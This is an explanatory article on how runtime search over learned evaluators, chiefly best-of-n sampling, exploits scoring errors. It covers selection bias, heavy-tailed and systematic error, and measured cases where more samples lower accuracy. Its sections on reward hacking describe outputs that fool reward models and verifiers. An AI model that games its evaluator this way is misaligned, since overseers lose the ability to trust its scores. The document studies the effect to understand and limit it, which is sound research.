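# How runtime search exploits errors in learned evaluators

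## Learned evaluators, runtime search and amortized policies

In many AI systems, one model generates several options, a second model scores them, and the system returns the option with the highest score. The second model learned to score from examples, so some of its scores are wrong, and searching for high scores can select an option that it overrates.

In a hypothetical example, someone asks a chatbot which of two loans is cheaper. A language model writes 1,000 answers, and a scoring model trained on people's past choices between pairs of answers rates each one. Among the first 50 answers, the top score goes to a short reply with correct arithmetic. Among all 1,000, it goes to a long, confident reply with a neat table and a mistake in the interest calculation, because people in the training data tended to choose long, confident replies and the scoring model is poor at detecting arithmetic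 errors. The system returns the long reply, so generating twenty times as many answers has produced a worse result.

The proxy score is the value the scoring model assigns to an option, and the true score is the option's actual value by the standard the scoring model was meant to capture. The base policy is the model that proposes options before any selection or further training, which here is the language model that wrote the answers. Going from 50 answers to 1,000 raised the proxy score and lowered the true score. This stage is called overoptimization, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Part of the cause is selection bias, the tendency of the highest of several noisy scores to be an overestimate.

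*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused failures, overfitting and overoptimization. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model earns higher proxy scores even on new examples, but the proxy doesn't quite measure what people want.

### Learned evaluators

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores outputs, steps or positions. The term covers reward models, process reward models and value networks, which differ in what they score and where their training labels come from.

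A reward model scores a whole output. Developers usually start from a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a text into a single number. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person preferred. The standard training method, as Lambert sets it out, assumes that the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given the prompt $x$, is

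$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Training adjusts $r$ so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A lead of one point then means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points means 88%. Only differences count. Adding ten points to every score would change none of the predictions, so a high score taken by itself carries no guarantee of quality.

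A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. For the dataset PRM800K, human labelers checked solutions step by step. Labeling by hand is slow, and much of the field has moved to automatic labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes some pipelines that find faulty steps with formal verification tools and others that use tree search to locate the first error in a solution. Another approach continues a solution from an intermediate step and records whether the continuations reach the right answer. Human labelers judge whether the step itself is correct, while the continuation method measures whether a particular model can reach the right answer from there, which a model can sometimes do even after a wrong step.

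A value network predicts the eventual result from a position or state. Its developers train it on positions paired with the results that followed, to reduce the squared difference between prediction and result. The best-known example comes from AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a professional player on the full-sized board in 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports that the team first trained the value network on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share one result, and the network memorized the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on unseen ones. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program played against itself, and the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

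That repair worked for positions like those in the new dataset, but it doesn't ensure accurate predictions for very different positions. Every learned evaluator has this limitation. Training reduces the average error over the training examples, so it tends to correct wrong scores where examples are plentiful. Where there are few or none, the score is an untested extrapolation. A reward model trained on ordinary answers may give a sensible score to another ordinary answer and an absurd one to a page of repeated rare words. These errors matter more when a system searches for high scores, because that goal doesn't limit the search to ordinary answers.

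### Runtime search

Runtime search means generating several options at decision time and choosing among them by their proxy scores. It is also called explicit optimization or direct optimization. Most of what follows concerns four such procedures.

Best-of-n is the simplest runtime search method. The system draws n complete outputs from the base policy, scores each with a reward model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The base policy does not change. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a query, often use related techniques.

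Beam search applies the evaluator before the output is complete. In the version that *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes for reasoning problems, the system extends K partial solutions by one step to get N candidates, scores these with a process reward model and keeps the best K. It repeats this until the solutions are finished, so a low score at an early step rules out every solution that could have continued from that step.

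Minimax is a search method for games between two opponents. The program lists its own moves, the replies to each, the replies to those and so on, then works backwards, assuming each side picks the move that is best for it. A chess game lasts about 80 moves, with about 35 legal moves per position, and a Go game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 per position, so a program cannot follow every line of play to the end. It stops at some depth and uses an evaluator's score in place of the real result.

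Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree unevenly because each simulation favours moves that have done well so far or that the program has seldom tried. The simulation follows such moves down from the current position, adds a new position at the bottom of the tree and evaluates it. The program then updates the average score of every move on the path. After thousands of simulations, it typically plays the move it tried most often.

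Search procedures differ in how many times they call the evaluator and in how they use its scores. Best-of-n takes a single maximum over finished outputs. Minimax takes maxima and minima at alternate levels of the tree. Monte Carlo tree search averages many scores, which should dilute the effect of a single bad one.

### Amortized policies

An amortized policy is a model trained in advance to map a situation directly to an output, without using an evaluator when it acts. It is called amortized because training takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over all the cases the model later handles. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example from a model of handwritten digits, where solving a batch of 1,024 optimization problems from scratch took 8 seconds and a trained network produced solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds.

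The AI researcher Beren Millidge put the contrast between direct and amortized optimization into two formulas. They come from statistical inference, where the task is to work out an unknown quantity $\theta$ from an observation $x$. The direct optimizer starts afresh for each case:

$$\theta^{\star}_{\text{direct}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(\theta; x)\,\|\,p(x,\theta)\,\big]$$

Here $p(x,\theta)$ is the joint probability of the observation $x$ and the unknown $\theta$ under a statistical model, and $q(\theta;x)$ is an approximate distribution for the unknown, which the optimizer adjusts until it fits. $\arg\min$ means the setting that minimizes the expression after it. (Strictly, the search is over the settings that determine $q$, but the notation uses $\theta$ for both these settings and the unknown.) KL is a measure of mismatch, explained below. The optimizer must repeat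 the search for each new $x$.

The amortized optimizer instead fits one function to a dataset of solved cases:

$$\phi^{\star} = \arg\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(D)}\big[\,L\big(\theta^{\star}, f_{\phi}(x)\big)\,\big]$$

The dataset $D$ consists of pairs $(x_1,\theta^{\star}_1), (x_2,\theta^{\star}_2), \dots$, each an observation with its known solution. The function $f_\phi$ is typically a neural network with adjustable parameters $\phi$. The loss $L$ grows as the network's answer moves away from the solution $\theta^{\star}$, and $\mathbb{E}_{p(D)}$ is the average over the dataset. The minimization yields a set of parameters, written here as $\phi^{\star}$, though Millidge labels the result an amortized $\theta^{\star}$. The answer for a new case $x$ is then $f_{\phi^{\star}}(x)$, which takes a single pass through the network and no search.

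The second formula leaves out an important way to train such a policy. Amos distinguishes learning from known solutions, as above, from learning on the objective itself, where the model produces an answer, the objective scores it, and training adjusts the parameters to improve the score. Reinforcement learning on a reward model is of the second type, with the proxy score as the objective. The resulting amortized policy doesn't use the reward model when it acts, but it can still reproduce the reward model's errors because it was trained on its scores.

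The measure in the first formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution $P$ and an original distribution $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a base policy that answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and a trained policy that answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence of the trained policy from the base policy is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the base policy had said "yes" only 1% of the time, reaching the same 90% would have taken about 3.8 nats. Making a rare output common is a long move; making a common output a little more common is a short one. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the first example gives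 0.51. Researchers nonetheless speak of KL as a distance, and they use it as a rough gauge of how much optimization a method has applied to a base policy.

### Hybrids

Most strong systems combine an amortized policy with runtime search. AlphaGo uses both, along with a learned evaluator. Its policy network, trained on human games to predict expert moves, gives each legal move $a$ in position $s$ a prior probability $P(s,a)$. At each position in the tree, the search chooses the move with the largest $Q(s,a) + u(s,a)$. $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation from simulations that passed through the move, and $u(s,a)$ is a bonus proportional to $P(s,a)/(1+N(s,a))$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits so far. The search therefore favors moves with high priors early on and relies more on the evaluations as visits accumulate. To evaluate a new position, AlphaGo averages the prediction of its learned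 evaluator, the value network, with the result of one quick game played from there to the end.

Silver and colleagues also measured each part's contribution on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. The full single-machine program rated 2890, while the policy network without search rated 1517. Removing the value network lowered the full program's rating to 2416, and removing the quick games instead lowered it to 2177. Search over a learned evaluator can therefore add a lot of playing strength, and it added more here when the evaluation included the results of quick games as well as the network's prediction.

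Two of AlphaGo's design choices bear on evaluator error. It plays the most visited move rather than the one with the highest average value, because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers. Its search also uses a network trained on human moves, which worked better there than a stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best.

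Search can also be used to train the policy. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* introduced AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, in which a network learns to predict the moves that the program's own search selects. The improved network then strengthens the next round of search. Language-model developers do something similar in rejection sampling, where they generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keep those that a reward model scores highest and train the model to produce answers like them. Lambert calls best-of-n a close relative because it generates and scores answers in the same way but doesn't train the model. The same reward-model mistake that would affect one user's answer in best-of-n becomes a training example in rejection sampling.

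### What the comparison has to hold fixed

Does searching at decision time expose more of an evaluator's errors than training a policy on its scores? Millidge argues that amortized policies are likely to be much safer because their behaviour tends to stay close to their training data. Testing this requires using the same evaluator and base policy for both methods, measuring the true score independently, and defining what counts as exposing more errors.

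Search and reinforcement learning can be compared by error per unit of optimization or by total error. In the first comparison, both methods move the same KL distance from the base policy, say 3 nats, and we measure how far the proxy score overstates the true score. In the second, each method runs as far as its users actually run it. The two comparisons can give different answers because the methods usually move different distances. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning typically ends at a much larger KL distance than best-of-n, whose distance grows only with the logarithm of n. In an invented example, best-of-n overstates the true score by 0.10 points per nat and stops at 4 nats, while reinforcement learning overstates it by 0.05 points per nat and continues to 20. Search then has twice the error per nat, but the trained policy has the larger total error, 1.0 points against 0.4.

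Even the per-unit comparison is approximate. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction, so two policies 3 nats from the same starting point may produce quite different outputs. For game-playing programs, lookahead depth or the number of simulations is a more natural unit, and neither converts neatly into nats.

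## Why picking the highest score picks out errors

Suppose an evaluator is right on average and its mistakes are pure chance. Choosing its highest-scoring option still tends to pick out a mistake. An option can come top because it is good or because it drew a flattering error, and the winner among many has usually had some help from both. To see how much, write $V$ for an option's true score, $X$ for the evaluator's error and $U$ for the proxy score:

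$$U = V + X$$

### Selection bias worked out

In the simplest case, the true scores and errors are all independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances add, so the proxy scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the highest of 16 proxy scores averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.

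The true value and the error have the same distribution, so the best guess splits the 2.50 equally between them. On average, the chosen option is worth 1.25 and the other 1.25 is error. Each error averaged zero before the selection, so the selection alone created the bias.

With 1,000 options, the top proxy score averages 4.58, of which 2.29 is true value and 2.29 is error. For large $n$, the highest of $n$ standard normal draws grows slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, and the winner's error grows in proportion. The formula overestimates at practical sizes, giving 3.72 for 1,000 draws when the real average is 3.24. Searching sixty times as many options has added about one point of error, but also about one point of true value.

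When the spreads differ, so does the split. If both parts are normal with mean zero, the expected true score of an option with proxy score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$ are the standard deviations of the true scores and the errors. Eric Neyman, in *How much do you believe your results*, applies this to trials of health interventions. If the noise in a trial is as large as the spread in real quality, an intervention that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. If the noise is three times as large, the expected quality is only 0.4.

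### Disappointment and decline

Writers on Goodhart's law often treat two different effects as one. The first is disappointment, where the winner is worth less than its score. The second is decline, where the winner of a larger search is worth less than the winner of a smaller one. The search over 1,000 options above has a disappointment of 2.29 points but no decline, since its winner is worth about a point more than the winner among 16.

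Disappointment turned up early in reinforcement learning. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced failures of Q-learning to it. A Q-learning program estimates the value of each action in each state. It moves each estimate toward the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and for that best value it takes the maximum of its own noisy estimates. If $n$ actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the maximum is too high by

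$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

on average. With five actions, that is two thirds of the largest possible error. The bias shrinks when one action is clearly better than the rest, and it vanishes when the error ranges of the best two don't overlap.

In Q-learning, the inflated value then becomes part of the target for the previous state, and the error spreads back along the path. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that for a path of 60 steps with five actions and a final reward of 1, learning should fail unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0094. They also trained a simulated robot to steer around an obstacle to a goal. With one type of neural network, the learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1. The errors compounded until the robot's choices got worse too. Taking a maximum over noisy estimates can therefore do harm during training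 as well as at decision time.

Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* later introduced a remedy that uses one set of estimates to pick the action and a second set to value it. The errors that led to an action being picked then don't inflate its reported value, though the method sometimes underestimates that value instead.

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) gave the same bias that name in decision analysis, where firms rank projects by estimated value. In their example, also given in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is overestimation. With 30 such alternatives, it would average about 2.04. The bias is smaller when the true values lie further apart. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected a simulation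 error in the paper in 2007.

Their remedy is Bayesian. The statistician Andrew Gelman also proposed a Bayesian remedy, and he recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that he published his overlapping paper a year after theirs. Roughly, the analyst shrinks each estimate toward what is typical for options of its kind. In the example of 1,000 options, that means halving every score. Halving removes the disappointment, but the same option still ranks first. So when all the scores are equally noisy, people who rely on the inflated scores overestimate the winner but don't choose the wrong option as a result.

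### Why equal, thin-tailed noise gives no decline

Compare two possible true scores for an option, a lower one $a$ and a higher one $b$. The proxy score $u$ favors $b$ over $a$ by the ratio of the chances of the two errors that would have produced it. For standard normal errors this ratio is

$$\frac{f(u-b)}{f(u-a)} = \exp\!\Big((b-a)\,u - \tfrac{1}{2}(b^2-a^2)\Big)$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the error. Since $b-a$ is positive, the ratio rises with $u$. This holds for every pair of true scores, so a higher proxy score is always evidence of a higher true score.

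If the options are independent draws from the same pool, the winner's expected true score depends only on its own proxy score. Adding options cannot lower the top proxy score, so it cannot lower the winner's expected true score either.

The argument extends beyond the normal distribution to any log-concave error density, meaning one whose logarithm is a straight line or curves downward. Bradley Efron proved in 1965 that the argument holds when the true score and the error are independent and both log-concave. In *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²*, Saumard and Wellner (2017) derived a more general formula, which implies that log-concave error is enough as long as the error and the true score are independent.

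Exponential error, whose log-density is a straight line, is the borderline case. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) combined it with true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, the expected true score rises and then levels off. They call this "weak Goodhart", where further optimization is useless, and use "strong Goodhart" for cases where further optimization does harm.

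So a decline can occur only if at least one of these assumptions fails. The noise may be larger for some options than for others, it may have heavy tails, or the error may be systematic rather than random.

### Noisier scores on unfamiliar options

Experiments on Atari games have found that learned values are noisier in unfamiliar states. In a hypothetical search, one familiar option has a true score of 1 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other options are unfamiliar, with true scores of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. All the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero.

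| Unfamiliar options | Chance of a wrong pick | Average proxy score of the pick | Average true score of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 41% | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| 7 | 70% | 1.46 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 92% | 1.75 | 0.08 |

A single unfamiliar option beats the familiar one only if the evaluator overestimates it by at least about one standard deviation, which happens about one time in six. With fifteen unfamiliar options, at least one nearly always beats it. The proxy score rises down the table while the true score falls almost to zero. In the last row, the search does hardly better than a random pick from the 16 options, which would have an average true score of 0.06.

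Bayesian shrinkage would change the ranking here by discounting the unfamiliar scores far more than the familiar one. But it requires knowing which scores are noisy. Neyman works through a case where half the health trials have noise with standard deviation 1, half have 3, and the reader can't tell which is which. A moderately high score is encouraging, but a very high one probably came from a noisy trial. Expected quality therefore climbs to about 0.64 at a score of 2.6, falls to about 0.52 at 4.5, and then starts to climb again. If the noise levels instead follow a log-normal distribution, so that a few trials are extremely noisy, expected quality peaks at 0.57 for a score of 2.8 and doesn't rise again at higher scores.

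Making an evaluator more accurate on the best options can make search worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true scores are standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre options, those with true scores between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large positive errors, so extreme selection yields an option with a true score of no more than about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but by the ratio argument above it should be 1, because the best mediocre options need the smallest errors to reach a given score.) If every option had the same error distribution as the mediocre ones, the expected true score of the selected option would grow without limit as selection became more extreme.

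### Heavy-tailed error

Decline can also occur when every option has the same error distribution, if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential curve:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X>x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t>0$$

An option can reach a proxy score of 8 with a true score of 4 and an error of 4, or with a true score of 0 and an error of 8. If both parts are standard normal, the even split is about nine million times as likely, because normal probabilities fall so steeply that one value of 8 is far rarer than two values of 4. Thomas and Kwa's forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* contrasts this with heavy-tailed densities proportional to $\exp(-\sqrt{|x|})$, which make the uneven split about three times as likely as the even one. With tails this heavy, a very high score comes almost entirely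 from one part, and if errors have the heavier tail, that part is usually the error.

The economist Tom Cunningham makes the same point about online experiments in *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024). An experiment that shows a 2% improvement, give or take 1%, is persuasive, but if it shows a 50% improvement with the same margin, someone has probably set it up wrongly.

Kwa and colleagues built on that post and its technical sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, to prove how the expected true score behaves in the limit of strong selection. They model search as accepting only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true score and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true score approaches the average of the unselected pool as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and the true scores have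 no upper bound, the expected true score grows without limit. In the heavy-tailed case, a little selection typically raises the expected true score at first, but further selection reverses the gain.

How strict selection can be before it does harm depends on how the errors and the true scores are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. When true scores lie in a fixed range, their rule of thumb is that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with the true score is safe only for selecting the top 14% of options. Safely selecting the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. But when the true scores also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the errors, the harm in their example appeared only at selection stricter than about one in four million, which a search over a few hundred options would never reach.

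Heavy tails also undermine KL divergence as a safeguard. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^3$. A policy that raises the chance of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand gains about 1.5 points of average proxy score, yet its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.013 nats. For standard normal errors, the same gain requires at least 1.1 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, for heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach any desired proxy score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no gain in true score.

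To test whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) were harder to interpret, but they didn't clearly show a heavy tail. Both tests measured proxy scores rather than errors, and 16,000 samples are too few to reveal much about an error that occurs once in a million outputs. Still, heavy tails are not the most likely reason for the overoptimization that other researchers have measured in reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depend on the true score, so that outputs with large errors tend to be bad.

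### Systematic error

Selection bias depends on chance errors in scoring, but a systematic error raises the score of every output that has some feature. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the example of length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In the training data, informative answers are both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. Searching for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

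That alone wastes the search without lowering the true score. The true score falls if the feature is harmful in large amounts. Let $\ell$ be an answer's length in hundreds of words, and suppose its true value is $4\ell-\ell^2$, which is highest at 200 words and negative beyond 400. An evaluator trained only on very short and 100-word answers might fit the straight line $3\ell$, which is correct at both lengths. At 200 words the proxy score is 6 and the true score is 4. At 300 words they are 9 and 3, and at 500 words they are 15 and −5. This evaluator has no random noise. A wider search finds longer answers, and past 200 words, the longer the answer, the worse it is. Averaging several evaluators with independent noise wouldn't help if they had all fitted the same line.

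El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a less obvious mistake. A recommendation algorithm adjusts what it shows a user, whose stated preferences drift toward whatever the user has already seen. The proxy formula for the user's satisfaction is correct except for one number, which makes it underestimate the drift. Across possible settings of the algorithm, the proxy and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. But among 100,000 settings, the one with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best available had one of 56,539.

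When the error depends on the true score, selection can also produce results worse than the pool average, which is the worst outcome in the limit for independent heavy-tailed error. Commenters on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that a pool-average result is hardly catastrophic and that independence is implausible. One pointed out that a human judge may rate ordinary research proposals accurately and still fail completely on one written to manipulate the judge. Thomas and Kwa replied that they wanted to show that problems can arise even with independent errors, and that failures outside the proxy's normal range are probably more important overall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an extreme case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. Selection can then drive the expected true score toward minus infinity, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at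 every level of true score.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, name four types of Goodhart effect, two of which require only selection. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score selects for noise as well as for the goal. They use a simple model in which the proxy is the true score plus normal noise, and they consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The evaluator may have learned too simple a rule, like the straight line fitted to short answers, or the relationship itself may change in the new region. The other two types are causal Goodhart, in which someone's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, and adversarial Goodhart, in which another agent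 exploits the proxy for its own ends.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart do not correspond exactly to disappointment and decline. Heavy-tailed independent error is regressional by definition, yet it causes decline. Noisier scores on unfamiliar options are closer to the extremal type, although the amount of noise changes there rather than the average relationship between score and quality. Gao and colleagues class their example of length bias as causal, but Manheim and Garrabrant reserve that term for interventions. A best-of-n system only selects among answers that already exist, so under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions its length bias is regressional if long answers are merely no better, and extremal if very long ones are worse.

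The types differ most in how easy they are to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends "just use Bayes" for the regressional type and likens the difference between the regressional and extremal types to that between interpolation and extrapolation. A developer can estimate an evaluator's noise on familiar outputs from held-out examples and discount its scores accordingly. For unfamiliar outputs, the right discount depends on the size of the evaluator's errors there, and the developer has few or no true scores with which to measure them.

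## Best-of-n sampling and the point where more samples hurt

Best-of-n leaves the base policy alone but changes what users receive. To describe the change, rank every output that the base policy might give to a prompt by its proxy score, and let $u$ be an output's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The highest of $n$ draws lands below $u$ only if all of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so the percentile of the chosen output has density

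$$p_n(u) = n\,u^{n-1}$$

At the very top this density equals $n$. Best-of-16 therefore makes the highest-scoring outputs 16 times as common as before, while outputs near the median become about 2,000 times rarer. The KL divergence from the base policy follows directly:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the pick comes from the top 0.1% |
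|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | over 99.9% |

The divergence grows slowly, but the last column changes a lot. If a reward model makes serious mistakes only in the 0.1% of outputs it scores highest, a developer who tests best-of-16 will hardly notice them, but at n = 1,000 they will affect most of the picks. The formula doesn't depend on the reward model's quality, so a scorer that gave each output a fixed random number would produce the same divergence.

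The formula is exact when no two draws can be the same output and no two outputs have the same score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound for language models, although researchers had often treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with 1 scoring higher. Best-of-16 almost always returns 1, so the divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.8. With more samples, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69, but the formula's value keeps growing.

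The formula overstates the divergence when samples repeat, because drawing an answer a second time doesn't move the distribution. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the overstatement is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For n = 1,000, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 nats if every output has a probability below about five in a billion. Paragraphs of text usually meet that condition, but yes-or-no answers don't.

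### When the true score peaks

Let $r(u)$ be the average true score of the outputs at proxy percentile $u$. The average true score of best-of-n is then

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

so the effect of extra samples depends entirely on the shape of $r(u)$. If the errors are independent of the true score and log-concave, $r(u)$ rises all the way to the top and extra samples never hurt, despite the selection bias. For a decline, the true score has to fall somewhere among the highly ranked outputs.

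In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) define inference-time reward hacking for any method with a parameter, such as $n$, that raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence as it increases. Hacking occurs when increasing the parameter past some value makes the true score lower than it was at that value, while the proxy score and KL divergence keep rising. They call the parameter value with the highest true score the hacking threshold.

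In one toy example, a sample's true score is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled to peak at 1, where $u$ is the sample's percentile by evaluator score. The true score rises until about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the 100th. One sample has an average true score of 0.19. Best-of-12 and best-of-13 tie for the highest average, 0.68. The average falls to 0.27 with 100 samples and to 0.03 with 1,000, which is much worse than taking a single sample.

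Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that $f(n)$ either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. Its main conditions are that the true score is bounded and that raising the tuning parameter favors higher percentiles in a regular way, as it does in best-of-n. They also assume that proxy scores have been converted to percentiles, which is a minor restriction.

As stated, the theorem is too general. Take $r(u) = u - u^{10} + u^{100}$, which is bounded between 0 and 1. Best-of-n then has an average true score of

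$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+10} + \frac{n}{n+100}$$

which rises to 0.553 at n = 4, falls to 0.447 at n = 26, and then rises again, reaching 0.918 at n = 1,000. The proof goes wrong by applying a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that itself changes with $n$. The conclusion does hold if $r(u)$ has at most one turning point, because best-of-n smooths $r(u)$ and cannot add turning points to it.

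Under that condition, there are four possible regimes. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish them by the slope of the true score at the two ends of the proxy ranking.

| Regime | True score as n grows | Slope at the lowest percentiles | Slope at the highest percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Up | Up |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Up | Down |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Down | Up |
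| Immediate decline | Falls | Down | Down |

The theorem does not show that hacking is inevitable for a given reward model, despite its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". Hacking is only one of the four regimes. The slopes are also an imperfect guide in practice. If the true score peaks at a low percentile, the turning point can fall below n = 1, so even the second sample does harm although the slopes match the hacking row.

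### Measured rises and falls

In the first of two experiments, Khalaf and colleagues planted the error themselves. A language model with about a billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's ratings served as the true scores. The proxy agreed with these ratings except among the top 5% to 20% of summaries, where the researchers reversed the order. As expected, the true score of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased. This confirms the arithmetic but can't establish how often real reward models have such errors.

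The second experiment used errors that arose in training. A 1.4-billion-parameter model had written 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the scores treated as true. The researchers then trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs of answers labeled by the original reward model. In half the conditions, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

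With some of the small reward models, the true score rose and then fell. This pattern was more pronounced with flipped labels and with less training data. With other models, the true score fell from the start, and in a few runs with flipped labels it fell or stayed flat before rising late. So at least three of the four regimes occurred in one experimental setup. However, the "true" scores came from another learned evaluator, so the experiment measured where a small model departs from a larger one, which may have its own errors.

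Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because each has a known answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported an early case using GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They fine-tuned a language model to solve the problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained a verifier to predict whether each solution's final answer was correct. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on new problems improved up to 400 samples, or about 5 nats, and then fell.

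Their explanation was that a wider search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large solution-writing model, which suggested to them that verifiers may rely on fairly coarse rules of thumb. Such rules can sort typical solutions well enough, but a wrong solution can happen to satisfy them.

The decline can start much earlier, so no single value of $n$ is safe for all reward models. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong and best-of-n got worse beyond 16 samples.

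Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report more recent GSM8K curves in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and selected among them with three general-purpose reward models. With all three, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. With the best one, OASST, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at 512 samples. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the harder MATH-500 problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems.

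In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David does, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct difference between Raymond's and David's amounts is 100 pounds. The top-ranked answer used algebra in numbered steps, but it halved David's 100 pounds instead of Sarah's 400 and arrived at 50. For another problem, the reward model ranked a short correct answer 976th.

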